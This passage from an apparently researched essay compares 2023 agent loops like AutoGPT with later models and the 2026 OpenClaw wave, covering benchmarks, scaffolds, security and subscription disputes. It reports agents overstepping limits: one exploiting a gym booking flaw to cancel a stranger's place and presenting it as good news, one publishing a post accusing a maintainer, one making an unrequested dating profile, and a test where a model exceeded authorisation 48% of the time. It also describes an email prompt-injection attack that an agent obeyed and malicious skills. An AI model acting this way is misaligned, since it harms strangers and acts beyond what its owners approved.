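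Since a model's developer cannot prevent people from writing agent loops, these proposals call for it to keep responding to the loops people write. Hobbyists would not need a licence, and most of the duties would fall on the developer. AutoGPT would have been easy to monitor this way, because its code was public and a tester could have run it on each new version of GPT-4.

According to a footnote in the paper, the plan depends on the model not having already spread, for example because it is still behind an API. Otherwise, the developer can't update its restrictions. The paper gives Meta's Llama as an example of how fast a model can spread. Meta let researchers apply for the model's parameters in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites against its terms. By April, BabyAGI had an option for running on Llama, and Meta could not have turned off the posted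 copies, whatever it learned from a later safety test.

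## The same loop with stronger models, and the same model with better loops

In the spring of 2023 GPT-4 was the best model on the market, so researchers could only compare it with weaker ones in the same loop, as Yang and colleagues did with their household games. By 2025 dozens of stronger models were on the market, and researchers ran them in loops about as simple as BabyAGI's. Others kept the same model and changed the software around it.

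### A hundred lines of Python

The closest thing to a rerun of 2023 is mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that fixes bugs in other software. The team behind SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, released it in July 2025 and included the code in a blog post on GPT-5 (SWE-bench, 2025).

The program sends the model a description of the problem and tells it to reply with its reasoning and exactly one command for bash, a text interface for controlling a computer. The program extracts the command, runs it, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. If a reply contains no command, or more than one, the program sends back a reminder of the format. If the output is 10,000 characters or longer, the program sends only the first 5,000 and last 5,000 characters, with advice on producing less output. The run ends when the model submits its work, or after 250 model calls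 or $3 in costs.

AutoGPT's scaffold was more elaborate than mini-SWE-agent's. It had about twenty commands, a searchable memory and a slot for self-criticism, while mini-SWE-agent has one tool and resends the whole conversation at every step. Mini-SWE-agent has no approval step in this test, where each run takes place in a sealed environment.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from Python projects on GitHub. Human annotators checked the problems for clarity. The agent changes the project's code and succeeds if the result passes a set of tests. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists scores for 84 models run in mini-SWE-agent. The times in the table are estimates of how long a human programmer would need.

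| Model in mini-SWE-agent | All 500 tasks | Tasks under 15 minutes (194) | Tasks of 1 to 4 hours (42) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 7.8% | 14% | 0% | $0.21 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 33.6% | 46% | 14% | $0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 73% | 14% | $0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 26% | $0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 40% | $1.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 74% | $1.92 |
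| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 97% | 100% | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 90% | $1.29 |

Changing the model raised the same kind of loop's success rate from 7.8% to 97%. The middle rows look a lot like AutoGPT's trouble in 2023, with Gemini 2.5 Pro making most of the quick repairs but failing at nearly all the long ones. If every task took 30 commands and one bad command ruined it, these scores would imply that Command A got about 92% of its commands right and Claude Opus 5 about 99.9%. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so the true figures are probably lower.

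The runs were also cheap. The SWE-bench team ran GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, on all 500 tasks for $18, or less than four cents each, and it scored only about five percentage points below GPT-5. The team wrote that "agents succeed fast, but fail slowly", and GPT-5 gained little after 30 steps.

These scores seem repeatable. According to Willison, Claude Opus 4.5 led the official leaderboard for the same loop in February 2026 with 76.8%, or two more solved tasks than Vals AI found.

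Better models may not account for the whole rise, though. The loop also changed a little between versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent. Version 1 searched the models' text for commands, while version 2 uses their built-in tool calling, and SWE-bench warns that results from the two are not necessarily comparable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models scored significantly higher after the research group upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026. The problems and their fixes are also public, so a recent model may have been trained on some of the answers. These factors make small differences near the top hard to interpret, but they are unlikely to explain most of the 89-point rise.

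A bigger gap in the comparison is that the Vals AI list omits GPT-4, the model AutoGPT's users had.

### From minutes to a working week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a longer series. Its unit is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

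*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half.

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend back 23 months to GPT-4's release gives GPT-4 a horizon of about five minutes. People were giving AutoGPT work that might take an afternoon. With *b* = 1, for illustration, a model with a five-minute horizon would complete a three-hour task about 3% of the time, and one with a 12-hour horizon would complete it 80% of the time.

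Progress then got faster. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

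The recent numbers are very rough. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR marked everything above 16 hours as unreliable with its tasks at the time. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its set in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% (METR, 2026).

A tenfold rise in time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 seems to have been near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so the first improvements after it would have looked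 larger on METR's chart than they were.

METR's series is weaker evidence than mini-SWE-agent for separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's, because METR does not hold the loop fixed. It tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits the model, and adjusts the scaffold to remove spurious failures. The results show how far models got in a suitable loop, and some of the gain since 2023 must come from better loops.

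METR's tasks are also tidier than most of what people asked of AutoGPT, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole. Faisal reports that in November 2026 no model met the standard on work that required judgement. A model that can make a software repair that would take a person a week may still give poor investment advice.

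### What a better scaffold was worth in 2023

Scaffolds could improve the models of 2023 quite a lot, at least in theory. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, to compare tools, prompts, scaffolds and other improvements made after a model's main training. If a model trained with an amount of computing *C* does as well with the improvement as a model trained with *C*′ does without it, the gain is *C*′/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the improvement helped as much as using five times as much computing in training.

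Davidson and colleagues describe AutoGPT but don't estimate the gain from using it. Their main estimate for an agent is for LATS, a much more careful scaffold that tries several possible actions, tests the results, reflects on failures and returns to the most promising branch. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 inside LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. By common estimates, GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much computing to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS used about 80 times as much computing per problem, with five attempts at each of up to eight levels and two model calls per attempt.

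They also estimated a gain of about 400 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. LATS scored 71 there and ReAct, a plain loop, scored 32. In a separate comparison without agents, GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 15 points, which they took as the value of ten times the training. The 39-point gap between the scaffolds then becomes

10^(39/15) ≈ 400.

This estimate is based on a line through two points, and Davidson and colleagues call it very uncertain. Its direction is more believable than its exact value. On a test with short answers, a good scaffold beat a simple one by more than the difference between two generations of model.

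The unit can't be applied to the tasks that made agents interesting, because a bare model can't browse the web or play Minecraft however much training it has had, so no value of *C*′ would match the agent. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that researchers tend to publish the tests on which their methods look best. Their figures suggest that hobbyists could have got more out of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by searching and checking, but not that any loop would have turned either model into the general assistant people wanted from AutoGPT.

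### One model, two scores

Scaffolds still made a large difference in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, compared one model in two scaffolds in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other scaffold, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next in a form outsiders cannot read. It also compacts long conversations by replacing older material with something shorter. Each row below compares the two scaffolds using the same model and reasoning setting.

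| Reasoning setting | Score, standard scaffold | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard scaffold | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

Better memory made the agent more successful and cheaper because it could reuse earlier work. The largest difference was 60 points, at the medium setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Retained reasoning and compaction tripled its score with no change to the model. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

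The gap between setups persisted in the next version. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The adapted setup therefore raised the score by about 30 points, while the upgrade from GPT-6 Astra raised it by fewer than eight on the standard setup.

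GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the standard scaffold was itself a record, so the headline of Ana Maria Constantin's Next Web article, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), goes too far in crediting the harness (another word for scaffold). The adapter also can't help a model whose reasoning isn't worth keeping. AutoGPT stored its model's written thoughts too, and often lost them, but remembering a bad plan perfectly would not have helped Corin find a mutual fund.

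More elaborate scaffolds do not always improve scores. Vals AI also ran two models in commercial coding agents, and both scored lower than in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 fell from 82.6% to 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 88.6% to 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code, although both runs cost less than half as much per task. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that Codex raised scores on a different programming test. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in a bare command-line loop and 54.7% in Codex, while its smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, rose from 37.4% to 52.1%. The older GPT-5 had gained 25 points from Codex.

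Those results fit a pattern in which a scaffold compensates for a model's weaknesses, and so matters less as the model improves. ARC-AGI-3 is the exception. The adapter supplies information that the standard scaffold discards, and a stronger model can't recover that information by reasoning.

### What changed inside the models

Because the simplest loops started to work, most of the improvement must have come from training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* briefly credits pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, along with reinforcement learning and alignment. Reinforcement learning bears most directly on loops. The developer gives the model a task with a checkable result, such as a program that must pass its tests, and lets it work through many steps. Training then makes the choices that led to success more likely. The human feedback used to train GPT-4 had mostly rewarded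 a good single reply. Training on whole tasks also rewards noticing an error and trying something else, which AutoGPT rarely managed.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January revision, links the faster growth since 2024 to spending on reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of the computing budget and could no longer be scaled up so quickly. Faisal reports a doubling time for November 2026 that still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not begun by then.

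Longer context windows made simpler agent loops possible. A single output in mini-SWE-agent can take up nearly 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 tokens. Three of those, plus the instructions, would have filled the original GPT-4's window of 8,192 tokens. The program can do without a memory store like AutoGPT's only because newer models can fit the whole conversation in their context windows.

The third change was vision, which Herd had named as the way around messy web pages. A model given a screenshot can find a button by its appearance and return the position to click. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer work, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

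OpenAI updated Codex when it released GPT-6 Astra, and its claim that web tasks now finish 1.9 times as fast covers both changes, so readers can't tell from it how much of the speedup came from the model. Evidence from model developers often has this problem because they have little reason to test a new model in an old scaffold.

Training also complicates any claim that the loop stayed the same. Later models were trained on records of agents at work, in which a thought leads to a command and the command to an output. Their training therefore covered the format that mini-SWE-agent uses, whereas AutoGPT's format was new to GPT-4 and had to be explained in the prompt. According to SWE-bench, its team released SWE-smith, a toolkit for training models to do this kind of work, two months before mini-SWE-agent. *How to game the METR plot* makes a related complaint about time horizons, that many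 of METR's longer tasks are cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems, which developers had been training their models to do. The range the post examines has only 14 tasks, so one or two more successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

The gains are still real, and they help a programmer with a broken program whether or not the model was trained on similar tasks. But developers did more than make their models generally more capable. Hobbyists had popularised the loops in 2023, and the companies then trained their models to work in them.

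### Who decided when loops would work

Richards and Nakajima could run GPT-4 in a loop, but they could not make it good at working in one. Model developers had to train that ability in, so they largely determined when it arrived. Scaffold writers could bring it forward a little. With LATS, GPT-3.5 wrote short programs about as well as a model one generation newer, at 80 times the running cost, and Voyager did better in Minecraft than a plain loop. For open-ended work on the web, nobody seems to have found a scaffold that made up for the model's weaknesses.

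OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to sell coding agents, but hobbyists could benefit without either company intending it. A model that has learned to issue one command, read the result and correct itself will do so in a stranger's hundred lines of Python as well as in its developer's product, as happened 84 times in Vals AI's test. A company could keep this ability exclusive to its own product only by refusing to sell plain access to the model, and OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra through its API.

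A developer can still shape how its model behaves in other people's loops. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond what they were authorised to do when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Restraint trained into a model stays in place whatever scaffold it runs in, whereas users could switch off AutoGPT's approval step. But that restraint is only as reliable as the training. Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra often went beyond its task, and called it "pretty misaligned".

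The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that model developers have taken back some of the scaffold too. In 2023 hobbyists had to provide the memory themselves, and AutoGPT kept it in a file on the user's computer. The memory that raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63% to nearly 100% consists of reasoning that only OpenAI's systems can read. Customers can turn it on with a setting, but they can't copy it to another company's model, and OpenAI could withdraw it.

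The same scores also show that a safety test using only the standard scaffold would have badly underestimated GPT-6 Astra, because changing two settings brought out the missing ability. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues had recommended that developers test models with the best scaffolds available and then leave a safety buffer, applying protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. They reasoned that few could repeat GPT-4's training, which had cost tens of millions of dollars in computing, but a great many people could afford to improve a scaffold.

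A developer has all of these powers when it keeps its model on its own servers. In 2023 the open-weight model Vicuna scored zero in AutoGPT's loop. GPT OSS 120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in 2025, solved a third of SWE-bench Verified in an equally simple loop. A model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that has usually published its models' weights, came within three tasks of first place in September 2026, at a thirteenth of the leader's cost. Vals AI still found closed models better on the whole. But by the time OpenClaw started a second hobbyist wave in 2026, its users could choose among capable models from many companies, so no single developer could decide for all of them whether a loop would work.

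## OpenClaw in 2026: a second hobbyist wave, with models that could act

On 24 November 2025 an Austrian programmer, Peter Steinberger, published a weekend project that relayed WhatsApp messages to a language model. He renamed it several times, to Clawdbot and Moltbot among others, and by the time he settled on OpenClaw, on 30 January 2026, it was famous. No other project has come as close to repeating what happened with AutoGPT. Like Richards, Steinberger had trained no model, gave his code away and attracted an enormous following within days, but he had much better models to work with.

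### An agent that stays on

OpenClaw runs continuously, whereas an AutoGPT run lasted only from when the user typed in some goals until the user gave up on it. OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, stays on in the background, on the user's own computer or a rented one, and passes messages between the user, the model and the tools. Users write to it in WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or another messaging app, and can also schedule tasks for it. A programmer writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly describes an agent that checks email at six every morning and drafts a reply, or even sends it, before its owner wakes up.

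To do this, the agent needs access to its owner's email account. People also connected it to their calendars, files, web browsers and command lines, whereas AutoGPT's default settings restricted it to one folder.

OpenClaw's memory is simpler than AutoGPT's. It has no vector database and keeps its notes in ordinary text files. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the main ones. `USER.md` describes the user, `HEARTBEAT.md` covers when and how to connect to other applications, and `SOUL.md` contains the rules for the agent's behaviour. Both the user and the agent can read and edit all of these files, so the agent can rewrite its own rules.

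Users add abilities to OpenClaw with "skills", which are mainly pages of instructions for using a tool. Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, a public registry. Adding a command to AutoGPT required writing a new function in the code.

OpenClaw also works with many companies' models. According to *Agents Unleashed*, the defaults in early 2026 were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, with models from OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies as alternatives. Some of these models could run on the user's own machine.

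### Two months of growth

Hardly anyone noticed the project until late January, when a post about it appeared on the programmers' forum Hacker News. It then gained 25,000 GitHub stars in one day, according to O'Reilly, about twice what AutoGPT gained on 13 April 2023. Steinberger reported in *Introducing OpenClaw* that the project had over 100,000 stars on 30 January and had drawn two million visitors in one week. Willison (2026) put the total at 196,000 stars on 15 February, more than AutoGPT has collected in three and a half years. On 2 March the total was 247,000.

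After that, growth was much slower. The only later count, more than 390,000 stars by October, comes from ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), a summary of a blog post, so it may not be reliable. If the count is right, OpenClaw gained fewer than 700 stars a day after 2 March, compared with about 6,000 a day in the first half of February.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) dates the boom using the project's own records. Programmers made 2,151 changes to the main code in December 2025, 16,832 in May 2026 and 7,124 in June. ClawHub had 33,399 skills on 20 March and 65,175 on 22 June, but the number of new skills per month had peaked in March. According to *OpenClaw 2.0 is here* (Franzen, 2026), public interest also peaked in March and had cooled substantially by the end of August.

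None of this shows how many people used OpenClaw. *Agents Unleashed* mentions millions of installations within a few days. That is hard to believe if the project had two million visitors in the same period, because nearly all of them would have had to install it.

Internet scans are better evidence because they find copies that are running. O'Reilly cites 135,000 copies exposed to the open internet, and *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that uses OpenClaw to try out a classification of agents, cites more than 500,000 in late March. Scans would miss copies that careful users had not exposed, so the number running may have been higher. But the two totals differ by a factor of almost four, even though both sources give the same figure of 15,000 for copies that an attacker could take over. The sources may have combined results from different scans. Even the lower total is firmer evidence of use than anything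 available for AutoGPT.

### What people got done

The O'Reilly writer named the agent Jarvis, bought a small computer for it, and connected it to the services they used for work. Jarvis was soon writing code and submitting it for review, running the daily team meeting, and deploying new versions of the software. This is one enthusiast's account, but a failed deployment is hard to overlook. In 2023, by comparison, even enthusiasts were posting their agents' reports about shoes.

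According to Franzen, Steinberger said the developers spent two months building "OpenClaw with OpenClaw" before they released version 2.0 at the end of August. The developers count 933 contributors and more than 16,000 proposed code changes in that release. They want their product to look good, and the figures don't show how much of the code the agents wrote.

Most of the uses people describe are more modest. One example in the OpenClaw announcement is an agent that watches an inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. Small businesses and freelancers have used OpenClaw to research possible customers. Jobs like these take a few steps, have an obvious end and recur daily, so they suit an agent much better than the goal "increase your net worth" did. At the other extreme, one user claimed that his agent had got itself a phone number, connected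 it to a voice service and called him in the morning.

No survey appears to measure how often ordinary users' tasks succeed. The evidence for OpenClaw is better than it was for AutoGPT, mainly because so many people kept giving OpenClaw real work.

### Accidents

TechSpot reports that in August 2026 an Australian asked his agent to book him into a morning session at his gym. He was fourth on the waiting list. In a message that Willison quotes, the agent told him it had discovered that the gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It had tried cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list, "and it actually went through", which moved the user up to third.

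The agent, which was running on Claude Opus 4.6, had found a security flaw, used it against a stranger and reported the result as good news. Its message is the only evidence quoted for the cancellation, and AutoGPT's users learned not to trust such messages. But a cancellation would be an odd thing to invent, and the model was certainly capable of finding the flaw.

In another case, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, closed a proposed code change that was clearly AI-generated. The account that submitted it, which Willison thinks was running on OpenClaw, replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of "prejudice". The exchange does not show how much of this the agent's owner had asked for.

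In February a computer science student, Jack Luo, found that his agent had made him a profile on a dating site for agents and was screening possible matches. He had told it to explore what it could do and connect to platforms for agents, but had not asked it to find him a date.

All three agents acted on people who had not agreed to deal with them, or spoke for an owner who had not approved the words. The nearest equivalent in 2023 was the restaurant booking in Lyon, which AutoGPT may never have made. The harm in these three cases was small, but they are only the ones that became news, so they are weak evidence of how often such things happen.

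### Security

Strangers can email malicious instructions to an agent that reads its owner's inbox. The researcher Matvey Kukuy did this to an OpenClaw agent, which acted on the instructions immediately, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre. OpenAI had warned developers about this kind of attack in 2023. The attack can do more harm when the agent can also send email and run commands.

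Other flaws were in the ordinary code. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes one in which OpenClaw accepted a connection address from a web link without asking the user, which let an attacker steal an access token and take over the installation. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, including 73 from a coordinated audit in roughly the first two weeks. Most weaknesses reported in advisories never lead to a break-in, and the total depends partly on how many people were looking for them.

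O'Reilly blames the exposed copies on OpenClaw's default settings, which it says opened the gateway to every network with no password. *ASTELD* says OpenClaw's developers meant the gateway for use on a single machine, and blames faulty installations, cloud hosting and users who exposed it on purpose. Both explanations could be true of different copies. In either case, the model developer had no part in the exposure.

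Skills were the other weak point. O'Reilly reports that researchers found more than 800 malicious ones on ClawHub, including some that stole passwords. Xiong and Zhang looked for signs that anyone was checking the skills, and found that 78% of the listings in June had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills they could read, 85% contained text that suggested a privileged ability, such as running commands or using passwords. This test was loose, because even a web address counted.

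ClawHub also ran three automated scanners, which gave conflicting results for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had assessed. To check which were right, Xiong and Zhang had two people with security experience review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers thought 69 of them needed a closer look. When the sample was weighted to represent the 276 skills it came from, the best scanner caught 61% of the skills that needed a closer look and the worst caught 22%. The reviewers flagged any definite concern, including poor safeguards, so the scanners may do better against outright malware.

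Version 2.0 brought stronger isolation, permissions and approval controls. Franzen judged that OpenClaw now had the security features it needed, "but not necessarily by default". One of the maintainers had warned in January that anyone who couldn't use a command line should stay away from it.

### Anthropic, Google and the flat-rate subscription

Anthropic acted first, objecting to the name "Clawd", a pun on Claude. Steinberger writes that its legal team "politely asked us to reconsider". He renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. The project drew its two million visitors that same week, so the objection probably deterred few people. The main losers were people who bought a cryptocurrency token that scammers had launched to exploit the project's popularity. Steinberger disowned the token, its price collapsed, and the scammers made millions, according to ADM+S.

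A more serious dispute was about money. AutoGPT's users paid OpenAI by the token. Many OpenClaw users instead connected the agent to a monthly subscription, which has usage limits but no charge per token. Companies price these plans for people, who don't use them around the clock as an agent can.

A rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose an agent wakes up every half hour, reads 20,000 tokens of notes and messages, and writes 500 tokens. It does this 1,440 times in a 30-day month. OpenClaw's *Anthropic*, a page of the project's documentation, gives the price of Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The agent then costs

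1,440 × (0.02 × $4 + 0.0005 × $20) = 1,440 × $0.09 ≈ $130

a month before it does any real work, against $20 for a basic subscription. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model at $0.10 and $0.50, the same routine costs about $3.

Google seems to have acted against this before Anthropic did. Paying subscribers lost access to its coding tools after connecting them to OpenClaw. One subscriber warned in *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a post on Google's developer forum, that power users would take their money elsewhere, and noted that the Chinese model makers Kimi and MiniMax were advertising their compatibility with OpenClaw. Google then reversed the bans, and a notice in another thread, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, announced that everyone affected would be unbanned automatically. The posts don't show how many subscribers had left by then.

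On 4 April, Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw use under Claude subscriptions. Subscribers could still run OpenClaw on Claude, but they had to pay by use. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that the company was giving priority to customers of its own products and API. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) put the increase for some users at up to 50 times their previous bill. Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the OpenClaw Subscription Loophole* adds that Anthropic's documentation barred outside products from offering a Claude subscription login without its approval.

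The policy then changed so often that it must have confused users. According to Clawdbytes (2026), a small site about the project, Anthropic staff told OpenClaw on 21 April that it could again work through Anthropic's own command-line program. In mid-May Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for outside agents, which VentureBeat called a major reversal of the April policy, so either the 21 April permission had covered only the command-line program or most people had missed it. On 15 June Anthropic shelved the credit plan before it had changed anything. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that outside apps still draw on the ordinary subscription limits, which is roughly how it worked in March.

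The project's records don't clearly show that the cut-off reduced use. The number of new skills had already peaked in March, and changes to the code kept rising until May. Axios reported that some users were exploring models they could run at home, but nobody seems to have published figures on which models OpenClaw's users chose before and after 4 April. The cut-off gave them a reason to switch, and switching was easy. The documentation lists subscriptions from OpenAI, Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI as alternatives to Claude.

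Anthropic let anyone who paid API prices run the same agent on the same model all night, unattended, so the restriction was not aimed at autonomy either.

### OpenAI hires the author

OpenAI took the opposite approach and hired Steinberger in mid-February, about three weeks after OpenClaw became famous. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quotes Sam Altman's promise that a foundation would house the program as an open-source project, which OpenAI would "continue to support". Steinberger had been losing up to $10,000 a month on running costs and had also heard from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to Fortune (2026). He chose OpenAI for access to its newest technology. MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI* quotes him saying that OpenAI already sponsored the project. By late March, when Heath (2026) had lunch with him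 at OpenAI's offices, he was sitting with the Codex team.

Steinberger had a conflict of interest in the subscription dispute. When he called Anthropic's cut-off a betrayal of open-source developers, he was working for Anthropic's main competitor, which stood to gain from it. In May, Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described OpenAI trying to lure Anthropic's power users to Codex, but the number who switched is unknown.

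The foundation looks after the code under the MIT licence, and OpenAI did not gain ownership of it by hiring Steinberger. Version 2.0 can set itself up with a ChatGPT subscription, a Claude subscription or a model on the user's own computer. The hire did give OpenAI the goodwill of the project's users and some influence over where the project went next.

### Governments and employers

In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, citing security risks such as leaks and deleted data. The restriction presumably reduced its use on office computers there, but it did little to stop Chinese companies from building on it. Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on OpenClaw, developers adapted it to DeepSeek's models, and several local governments announced measures to build an industry around it. The restriction doesn't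 explain why those developers moved to Chinese models, since it applied to OpenClaw regardless of the model it used.

Some employers banned it too. Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026) links to a 19 February story reporting that security fears had led Meta and other AI companies to restrict it. An employer can enforce such a ban on its own machines, but staff can still use OpenClaw on their computers at home. There are no figures on enforcement or on home use by staff.

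Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May his company was testing a desktop program based on it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that the agents run on, said in March that every company needed "an OpenClaw strategy".

### The two waves side by side

| | AutoGPT and BabyAGI, 2023 | OpenClaw, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Mostly failed at ordinary requests | Regular email and coding work, by users' own accounts |
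| Alternative models | Much weaker in the same loop | Several companies' models, some of them open-weight |
| Known harm | Wasted time and small bills | Strangers affected, passwords stolen, many computers exposed |
| Model developers' response | No known restriction by OpenAI | Google and Anthropic limited subscriptions, then relented; OpenAI hired the author |

The extra harm came partly from greater capability. AutoGPT also went beyond its instructions, as Corin's dinner party shows, but it got stuck on a page of recipes. The agent in the gym case drifted in a similar way and was competent enough to carry out its idea. Much of the rest came from what the agents could access. Someone who steals a copy of OpenClaw may also get its owner's email, whereas most copies of AutoGPT had little worth stealing beyond an API key.

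Both the model and the scaffold changed between the two waves, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of better models. O'Reilly credits better models above all, and the results from mini-SWE-agent support that view. But Steinberger also put the agent in a messaging app, gave it a schedule and connected it to accounts where it could do useful work. A 2026 model in AutoGPT's terminal window might have been as capable as OpenClaw but attracted far fewer people.

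The numbers are not strictly comparable either. By 2026 agents were writing code, publishing skills and opening GitHub accounts, so 16,832 code changes in a month took much less human effort than they would have in 2023. Far more people were also looking for security flaws. AutoGPT might have had a long list of advisories too if it had received the scrutiny that produced OpenClaw's 470.

The companies' positions had also changed. In the spring of 2023 OpenAI had no general agent of its own to protect, and it earned money from every call AutoGPT made to GPT-4. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both sold coding agents, and a subscriber who ran OpenClaw day and night could cost more to serve than they paid. Anthropic might have tolerated this use for longer if the flat rate had covered the cost.

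Interest in AutoGPT and OpenClaw fell within a few months of each program's rise, but OpenClaw's decline may not mean that people stopped using agents. People who gave up on AutoGPT mostly had nothing better to switch to. Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* observes that what made OpenClaw special is now everywhere, so many of its former users may be running another agent.
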